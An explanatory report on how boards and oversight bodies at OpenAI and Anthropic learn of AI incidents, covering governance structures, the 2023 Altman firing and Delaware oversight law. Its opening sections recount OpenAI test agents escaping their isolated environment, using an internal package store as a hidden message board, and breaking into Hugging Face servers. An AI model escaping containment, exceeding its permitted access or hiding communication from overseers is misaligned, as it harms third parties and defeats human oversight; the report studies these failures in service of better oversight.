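# How boards and oversight bodies at AI companies learn of incidents and near-misses

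## Who oversees an AI company and how news of an incident can reach them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have people whose job is to supervise the executives. These people sit on a board of directors, a board committee or, at Anthropic, a separate trust. The term "oversight body" covers all three. Members of an oversight body hardly ever see an AI system misbehave. An engineer or a monitoring tool picks up the first sign, and the news must pass through several layers of staff and management before it reaches anyone who can overrule the chief executive. Most of what a board knows about safety therefore comes from the managers it supervises.

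### Boards, committees, parents and trusts

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders usually elect the directors and can remove them, the board picks and oversees the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up some way for warnings to reach the board. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that does one job for the full board, such as checking the accounts or setting executives' pay.

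OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. A public benefit corporation (PBC), which Anthropic is too, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, but it also oversees safety practices in the business.

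OpenAI's two boards share many directors. When OpenAI adopted the structure in October 2025, every director of the charity except the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business. Delaware's attorney general wanted at least two of the charity's directors to be off the business's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second director who is not on the business's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Kolter and Christiano are observers on the business's board, so they can attend its meetings and see its papers but can't vote. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to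 be dazzled by the potential for profits."

A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it for a set purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counts just one share of that stock in October 2026. The share has no economic value, but it carries the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were outside counsel to Anthropic on the project, describe this power in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as resting with experts in AI and ethics. The trustees do not run the company, and Anthropic wrote when it announced the trust that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

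Most members of these bodies have, or had, their main career elsewhere. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the trustees as the heads of a global health charity and a Washington think tank, a Harvard astrophysicist and a former chair of the Federal Reserve, with a fifth seat vacant. When Fortune (2024) described the SSC, Kolter, a professor, chaired it, and its members included the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. Anthropic announced that the LTBT had appointed the sitting chief executive of the drug company Novartis to Anthropic's board.

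Outsiders have less to lose by disagreeing with management. Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity in the company and that it pays them only for their time and service. But outsiders with other jobs miss most of what an ordinary employee would overhear. Some board members are insiders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the charity's board, and Anthropic's chief executive and president, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on Anthropic's.

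### Incidents, near-misses and process failures

An incident is an event in which an AI system or the company running it causes harm or gets past a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents (models that use software tools and act on their own) got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

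A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because another safeguard held. The same report gives an example from 8 May, two months before the break-in. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach without internet access. It tried to get Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to fetch outside material for it, but the attempt failed. By 26 May other agents had used the same type of attack to reach the internet, which counts as an incident whether or not they did any damage there.

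A process failure is a required safety step that somebody skipped, did late or misreported. Suppose a company's rules require a team to check, before release, whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. If the team finishes the check a week after launch, that is a process failure even if the result is reassuring.

Boards have reason to spend time on events in which nobody was harmed. Directors cannot test a model themselves, so they rely on the company's procedures. If staff skip a check and no harm follows, the board continues to believe in a protection that was missing, and the next model to miss the check may be one that would have failed it. Near-misses matter because an early warning can give the company weeks to fix a problem, and OpenAI's record suggests how useful that time can be. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) highlights two moments from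 the company's account. An internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as an improvised message board about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. When that alert came, the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

It makes that concession "with the benefit of hindsight", which is fair. A research company presumably gets many odd alerts that lead nowhere, and nobody can show that a director who heard about the message board in May would have acted.

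### Four routes by which news arrives

Most news reaches the board in reports that executives write, present and answer questions about. Executives know the systems best, so this is a sensible default, and it probably works well for routine matters. But bad news reaches the board only if every layer of management passes it on, and the last person to decide whether the board hears it may be the person it embarrasses.

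An oversight body can also ask for information. Directors can request documents or call in the head of a team, and some bodies have a written right to do so. This right is most useful to people who already have a lead. For example, a director who has heard that agents were leaving each other notes in a software store can demand the logs. Without that lead, the director would only ask how testing is going and be told that it is going fine.

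Staff and auditors can alert the board to an incident if they have a way to reach it that bypasses the chief executive. An engineer might write to a director or use a whistleblowing line, and an auditor might report to a committee of outside directors. How much an outside review helps the board depends largely on who commissions it and who receives the findings. After the July break-in, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and worked with the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an assessment of the models' behaviour. If management commissions a review and is the only one to receive it, even a rigorous review leaves the board relying on management's reports, though with better evidence behind them.

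The remaining route is from outside the company, through the press, victims, independent researchers or regulators. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. For four days, an OpenAI director who followed the technology news could have known about the break-in before the company had traced it to its own agents. Official inquiries came later. By early November, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida acting individually. Alabama's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, which management would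 find hard to keep from the board.

Outside sources, though, can only report what somebody outside the company has noticed. A near-miss has no victim to complain about it, and a safety test that staff skipped usually leaves no trace beyond the company's own files. A board depends almost entirely on people inside the company to learn of either.

### Power to act, right to information, actual knowledge

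Public discussion of AI governance tends to conflate an oversight body's power to act, its information rights and its actual knowledge, though a body can have one without the others. A power to act is the authority to do something, such as stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. An information right is an entitlement to receive or demand certain information. Actual knowledge is what the body's members heard, and when they heard it.

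Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate clause entitles the committee's chair to the information that the business's board gets. Neither clause is evidence that the committee or its chair ever received a particular report. The main power of Anthropic's trust is over who the directors are, but it also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The right to notice doesn't let the trustees stop an action, so they would presumably have to work through the directors they elect.

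Actual knowledge is the hardest of these for an outsider to establish, because board minutes almost never become public, whereas a charter or an agreement with a regulator sometimes does. Aprill similarly told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company governs itself when the law requires it to publish so little.

The power to halt a release is weak without timely and accurate information. A board that learns of a launch afterwards cannot stop it, and the former director Helen Toner says OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. Even with good notice, an oversight body needs an accurate account of the risk to judge it well. Stokel-Walker explains that at OpenAI an internal group of safety leaders assesses each model and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can intervene,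 but it has to judge the risks from what others tell it.

The model behind most of the July break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The SSC's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so on paper it could have demanded changes in May or June. But with no launch date to prompt a review, somebody would have had to raise the matter with the committee.

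A board can miss an incident like this even if nobody lies. Its meetings last only a few hours, and management cannot pass on every alert, nor would the board be better off if it did. Someone has to select what the board hears, and the people who do so are mostly the ones it supervises. They can get the selection wrong even in good faith. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory. They took it offline, and the company put fixes in place over that day and the next. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. An executive who briefed the directors on 6 July could honestly have told them that a software store had been compromised and then repaired. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

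Nguyen and colleagues object to describing the July break-in as the work of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents, because those words draw attention to the model's behavior and away from managers' decisions about the environment it was in. They are writing about public investigations, but the same wording in a board paper would probably have the same effect on directors.

In most companies, the chair sets the board's agenda with the chief executive. Bret Taylor, whom OpenAI counts as an independent director, chairs both of its boards. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's agenda therefore probably starts with two members of management, though this is no evidence that Amodei has kept anything from the board.

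Who appoints an oversight body also affects how hard its members press for information. The LTBT fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes for the other three. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since picked their own successors in consultation with the company.

| Body | Whom it oversees | Who appoints it |
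| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The management of OpenAI, charity and business alike, on safety and security | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, from among its own directors |
| Anthropic's board of directors | Anthropic's management | The LTBT (four seats); stockholders, with the founders' company holding 50.1% of the votes (three seats) |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's board, through the directors it elects | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
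| An ordinary corporate board | The chief executive and other senior managers | The stockholders |

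## What OpenAI's directors say they were not told in 2022 and 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff threatened to quit en masse, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were two of those who left, and they have since described what they say management kept from them. Directors rarely discuss such things in public, so this is the best-documented case of an AI company's board depending on its chief executive for information.

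Toner spoke first, on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published a reconstruction of the firing based on insiders' accounts. In spring 2026, many of the people involved testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about OpenAI's mission and Musk's money, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors.

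The sworn testimony is better evidence than a podcast, but few of the witnesses were neutral. Musk runs a competitor to OpenAI. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who both testified about Altman's honesty, also run competitors. Sutskever had a reason to protect OpenAI too, since he still held a financial interest in the company and it had grown since he left.

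When Toner says nobody told the board something, she means the directors who did not work at OpenAI. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were directors as well as executives, and they presumably knew what the company was about to launch.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on the podcast that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. The South China Morning Post reported her claim at the time in *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She repeated it under oath in a video deposition (testimony that lawyers record before a trial). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she told the court she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about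 things", and she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him.

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, backs this up. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony alone would be weak evidence, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But McCauley, who has no such tie, also confirmed under oath that Altman had failed to inform the board before the release. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) printed that part of her deposition.

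OpenAI has said in its defence that ChatGPT's launch did not look important beforehand. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the firing, and Larry Summers, another new director, argued this in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. This is a decent argument, since directors do not need to approve every new way of using an existing model, and hardly anyone at OpenAI seems to have expected a hit.

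The reply does not really answer Toner's complaint. Telling directors about a launch takes much less effort than asking them to approve it, and an email on the morning of the release would have been enough. The reply also disputes how much the launch mattered but does not dispute the claim that nobody told the outside directors, which three of them have now made under oath. That claim is well supported. The seriousness of the omission is more debatable, and the stronger part of Toner's testimony may be that she had come to expect not being told.

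The directors also had gaps in their knowledge of GPT-4, the more powerful model that followed. Toner testified that OpenAI demonstrated it to the board in summer 2022. Later that year OpenAI let some outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses. One of them, Nathan Labenz, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* from an encounter with the board that its members did not know about GPT-4's jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and had not tried the model. This is one tester's recollection, but it is compatible with Toner's testimony. People who watch a demonstration see what a model does well, and to learn how it fails they would have to use it or hear from someone who had.

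### Disputed safety approvals

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint body called the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that was meant to approve certain model releases. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors. Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

On the podcast, Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they therefore could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She gave no examples, and the claim is too general to check. Its credibility depends on three episodes that became public later, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

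Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to a summary of Hagey's reporting in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This is the only one of the three episodes in which Altman is said to have told the directors something false about a safety approval.

McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the three enhancements was a factor in the firing, but she was agreeing with a lawyer's wording, not describing the contents of the DSB's files. Neither those files nor a record of what Altman told the board is public. Altman could have been careless or out of date, for example if he expected the other two approvals to arrive soon. Even so, the directors would have wrongly believed that those two features had been approved. They found out because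 a director looked into it.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the DSB's approval. In Hagey's account, an OpenAI employee stopped one of the outside directors in a hallway after a board meeting and mentioned the test. Neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up in the meeting.

In June 2024, Microsoft told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that its tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. After looking again, it conceded that a small test in its Bing search engine had used an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft said the DSB had not reviewed the test in advance but approved it afterwards. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the test was one of the incidents behind his firing. According to an extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the board discovered that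 Altman had not been forthcoming about a breach of the DSB's protocols.

It is less clear what Altman knew during that meeting. About eighteen months later, Microsoft's own spokesman got the facts wrong, so they may not have been obvious to everyone at the time. Still, an OpenAI employee knew enough to worry, and a director heard the news only because the two happened to meet.

**GPT-4 Turbo.** The third dispute is about a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Here Altman's alleged false statement was to Murati. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. When a lawyer asked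 whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

The directors got this story third-hand. Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in a memo for the outside directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, a defence lawyer questions him about that part of the memo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, though in 2023 he had thought he knew. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

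Murati's testimony fills much of that gap, because she spoke to both men. Altman's intent is still uncertain, since he may have left his conversation with the lawyer believing that the lawyer had said yes. There is no good evidence that anyone skipped the review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers nevertheless asked their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He may be right in principle, but the assumption contradicts what Murati told the same jury.

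### How executives brought evidence to directors

By autumn 2023 the outside directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner testified that the process leading to the firing began when Sutskever contacted her and confided his concerns. He then talked with all three, and at some point D'Angelo, or the three together, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims.

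Sutskever answered with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he alleged that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined executives and set them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. When Musk's lawyer asked why Altman did not get a copy, Sutskever said that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman.

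Sutskever was himself a director and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He told the lawyers that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in 2023. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. Yet he had seldom spoken to Toner or McCauley before that autumn. So for months one director seriously doubted the chief executive's honesty while others, with the same legal duties, knew little or nothing of those doubts. Sutskever was probably right that an earlier attempt would have failed, but his waiting meant that the board's composition determined when the information reached people who could act on it.

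Murati had her own reasons to be careful. According to Hagey's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *OpenAI #12*, after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Altman may have seen this as an ordinary way to handle a strained relationship, but it discouraged one of the board's best-placed sources from talking.

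The outside directors also thought they could face consequences for asking questions. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest to stay. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, so the concern had some basis. But Toner testified that the board had already discussed the issue and drawn the line at companies that trained their own advanced models, which Quora did not do. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director.

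The board also had not known that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was set up. He emailed Altman and the board about it, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership from the replies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Toner objected that Altman had been presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

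Altman also told directors things about each other. McCauley confirmed under oath that he had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. This came after Toner co-wrote an October 2023 paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Directors can easily check such a claim by talking to each other, and it seems to have damaged their trust as much as anything about the DSB. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave the board.

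As far as Sutskever knew, the directors did little to check the evidence they received. His memo suggested people they might talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up and recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors' secrecy hurt them after the firing. In Hagey's account, they did not want to reveal how much of the evidence had come from Murati, so they did not fully explain the firing to the staff or even to Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Murati testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification and wanted Altman back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

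This shows a weakness of informal escalation, though it doesn't make the screenshots false. The executives who passed on the evidence were at risk if identified, and the directors could not explain their decision without exposing them. A formal channel for staff might have helped, though the people involved were among the most senior employees.

### The reply from Altman and the new board

Altman has rejected the directors' account in general terms. In the week of Toner's podcast, he told a United Nations conference on AI that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection of events. At the trial, after other witnesses had described him as dishonest, he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When The Verge asked him why the old board had lost trust in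 him, he said that would be a better question for the board members.

Taylor said in a statement to the podcast that OpenAI's directors were "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". In The Economist, he and Summers wrote that they did not accept Toner's and McCauley's claims and had found Altman highly forthcoming in their own dealings with him. They were better placed than most people to judge this, but only for the period since they had joined the board, which was after the events in dispute.

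They relied mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of the new board commissioned in December 2023 to examine the events that led to the firing. According to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement of the results, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever, and went through more than 30,000 documents. The review was a serious effort and drew on far more material than any journalist has seen.

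WilmerHale concluded that the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in their relationship and a loss of trust between them. The firm ruled out worries about unsafe products, the speed of development or the company's finances as the cause (The Japan Times, 2024). It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

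The finding about product safety concerns why the directors acted, though people often read it as a rebuttal of Toner. On that point the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner has also denied that an alarming technical advance prompted the firing, and says that the directors could no longer believe Altman. Similarly, Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a report in which Murati says that her own issue was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. A director can be unworried about GPT-4's safety and still object to being told, wrongly, that two of its features had been approved.

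The words "did not mandate removal" are ambiguous too. They could mean that the lawyers found the directors' claims wrong or trivial, or that they found some of the claims true but not serious enough to force a board to fire Altman. OpenAI published a summary but kept the report private. The summary does not say whether Altman misstated the DSB's approvals, or what he knew about the India test. Zilis testified that what bothered her most about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

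McCauley also doubted Taylor's independence. Altman had proposed him as a director before the firing, and she recalled that Taylor may himself have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. D'Angelo, who had seen Sutskever's memo and voted to fire Altman, stayed on the new board, which unanimously backed Altman's leadership after the review. WilmerHale's work may have changed his mind about the facts, or he may have decided that OpenAI was better off with Altman regardless. Either way, he knew the case against Altman as well as anyone and was still willing to keep him, and Toner's and McCauley's supporters should give that some weight.

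### A security breach that reached the board

The directors did hear about at least one serious incident. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz of The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. The executives did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

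Altman's management therefore did not keep all bad news from the directors, but the breach was easy to report. OpenAI was the victim, so no executive had to admit to bypassing a safety check. Once the whole staff knew, the directors were also likely to hear of it from somebody. Reporting the India test would have required such an admission, and not all of the staff knew about the test.

### What a written rule would have caught

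The directors say they were not told about some things and were misinformed about others, and these problems need different remedies. A rule requiring managers to report certain events addresses the first problem fairly well, but it helps much less with false reports unless the directors also get the information from someone else.

| Event | Alleged failure | Rule that would probably have caught it |
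| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch of ChatGPT | Silence | Management gives all directors written notice before any new public product |
| Three GPT-4 features | Misstatement to the board | The DSB sends its decisions directly to the directors |
| GPT-4 test in India | Silence about a process failure | Anyone who finds a release without approval reports it, and a named officer tells the board within days |
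| GPT-4 Turbo | Misstatement to an executive | A lawyer must confirm in writing that a model needs no review |
| Startup Fund | Silence | Directors declare their financial interests in writing every year |

A reporting rule that covered only new models could have missed ChatGPT's launch, because ChatGPT ran on a model from a family that was already on sale. Microsoft ran the test in India, so a rule that bound only OpenAI's staff would have worked if one of them had found out in time. Otherwise, OpenAI would have needed a contract that required Microsoft to report as well.

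Requiring a report on safety approvals at every meeting would not have been enough in the case of the three features. If Altman had written that report, it would presumably have contained the same mistake. The directors needed the DSB's own list of decisions, which is roughly what Toner had to look for. OpenAI's SSC, which might now ask for such a list, did not exist yet.

With GPT-4 Turbo, the safeguard was one executive's phone call or message to a lawyer rather than a rule. It worked because Murati was suspicious enough to check and senior enough to insist on the review. Had she taken Altman's word, the model might have been released without it, and the directors would have had no obvious way to find out. She prevented that, but they still heard of the episode only because Sutskever was collecting evidence against Altman. If there had been a duty to report such near-misses, the directors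 would have learned of it sooner, and Murati would have had some cover because she could have said that the rules required her to report it.

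## What directors are legally required to know

Toner and McCauley blame management for what OpenAI's board did not know, but Delaware law gives directors part of the responsibility through the duty of oversight. This duty applies to the boards of OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic because both are Delaware corporations. It does not require directors to know about any particular incident, and courts seldom hold them liable for what they didn't know.

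### Missing systems and ignored warnings

Delaware's rule on board oversight used to be more lenient. In Graham v. Allis-Chalmers (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. The Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears Delaware's company cases, changed this in 1996. Stockholders had sued the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to fraud in a case about payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that a board must try to make sure the company has a reasonable reporting system. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, quotes Allen's standard, under which the system should give senior management and the board "timely, accurate information" about legal compliance and business performance.

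The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Under that decision, directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system (an "information-systems claim") or if they have one but consciously ignore its warnings (a "red-flags claim"). The court treated both as disloyalty. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a director who loses one of these cases could owe the money personally.

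Stone also shows how little a board has to do. Staff at AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Its directors still won because the bank had a system of compliance staff and committees that reported to the board, even though that system had failed.

### Why claims usually fail

To hold directors liable, a stockholder has to show bad faith. According to a passage quoted in Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), the directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or have ignored red flags. Directors who build a poor system or misjudge a warning are not liable, even if they are grossly negligent.

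The claim is also hard to bring procedurally. It belongs to the company, so a stockholder who wants to sue must usually show that the board cannot fairly decide whether to do so, for example because at least half its members are likely to be liable themselves. The stockholder must allege specific facts to support this before being able to question witnesses or demand emails in the lawsuit.

Directors who respond to a problem are usually not held liable, even if they respond poorly. McDonald's stockholders alleged that its directors had failed to deal with red flags about widespread sexual harassment. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023), the court dismissed the claims because the stockholders had criticised the directors' efforts without showing bad faith.

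The law also protects directors whom management misleads. Laster notes that a board may rely on an officer in good faith if it has no reason to know that the officer is failing at the job. This protection seems fair, since few outsiders would join a board if they could be held liable for other people's lies, but it gives directors little legal reason to check what a credible-sounding chief executive tells them.

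Hardly any oversight claims against directors reach trial. A stockholder case against Meta's directors and officers did in July 2025, and Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, describes it as perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to get that far. The stockholders sought $8 billion. The parties settled on the second day of trial, so the court never ruled on the directors' conduct.

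### Risks central to the business

Until 2019, a board could defend itself fairly well by pointing to its managers' compliance work. Then Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, revived a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker whose products had killed three people through listeria contamination. Food safety was the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream, yet Blue Bell's board had no committee for it and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the minutes gave no sign that the directors heard about them.

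Blue Bell's defence was that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* explains why this failed. Managers decided whether those briefings covered food safety, and the court thought the directors' duty "would be a chimera" if that arrangement was enough for a risk "essential and mission critical" to the company. Directors had to make their own effort to set up board-level monitoring.

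This duty is the most useful part of Delaware law for a board that depends on its chief executive for news, because it makes directors responsible for seeking information that management doesn't volunteer. Its demands are still modest. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that Marchand restated the existing duty with more emphasis but did not change it substantially. The court required directors to try to set up an oversight system and left the design to them.

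### Officers' duty to report upwards

Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, extended the duty to officers (senior executives) in January 2023, in a case against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Stockholders alleged that Fairhurst harassed employees himself, that his department ignored complaints, and that he did not report the problem to the directors.

Laster reasons that officers have a duty to "address or report upward" the red flags they see, because a board typically meets only six to ten times a year and relies on officers for information. The duty usually covers only an officer's own area, but an officer with credible evidence that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it concerns someone else's area. Laster defines red flags broadly, to include information the board would want to have.

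At an AI company, this would make a head of security or safety legally responsible for reporting problems upward. An officer who learned that AI agents had escaped from a test could face a claim for deliberately keeping it from everyone senior, but probably not for misreading the alert, or for reporting it to the chief executive and hearing nothing more.

The precedent has limits. Laster later dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too. The title of Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) suggests that the stockholders lost over whether they could sue on the company's behalf. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes the extension to officers as still debated. A 2005 case that Laster cites also leaves some doubt about whether officers are liable for not telling the board about a problem. A federal appeals court allowed a claim against officers of Tower Air who had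 allegedly done nothing when the airline's safety director told them about maintenance problems, but it was "less sure" about their alleged failure to tell the directors.

### What Boeing's board lacked

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's stockholders sued its directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed the oversight claim to go ahead on both grounds, that the directors had no oversight system and that they ignored red flags.

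No committee of Boeing's board had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial and compliance risk. Safety was not a standing item on the board's agenda, so when the directors discussed the 737 MAX before the crashes, they talked mostly about production and sales. Boeing had no rule that required managers to pass safety reports to the board. Staff raised safety concerns and managers had a process for reviewing them, but that process did not include the directors.

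Zurn inferred most of this from what was missing in the records. Boeing had given the stockholders more than 44,000 documents before they filed their complaint. If the board had regularly discussed safety, its minutes should have shown it, and Boeing would have had every reason to hand those minutes over. Zurn therefore found it reasonable to infer that the board had not held those discussions.

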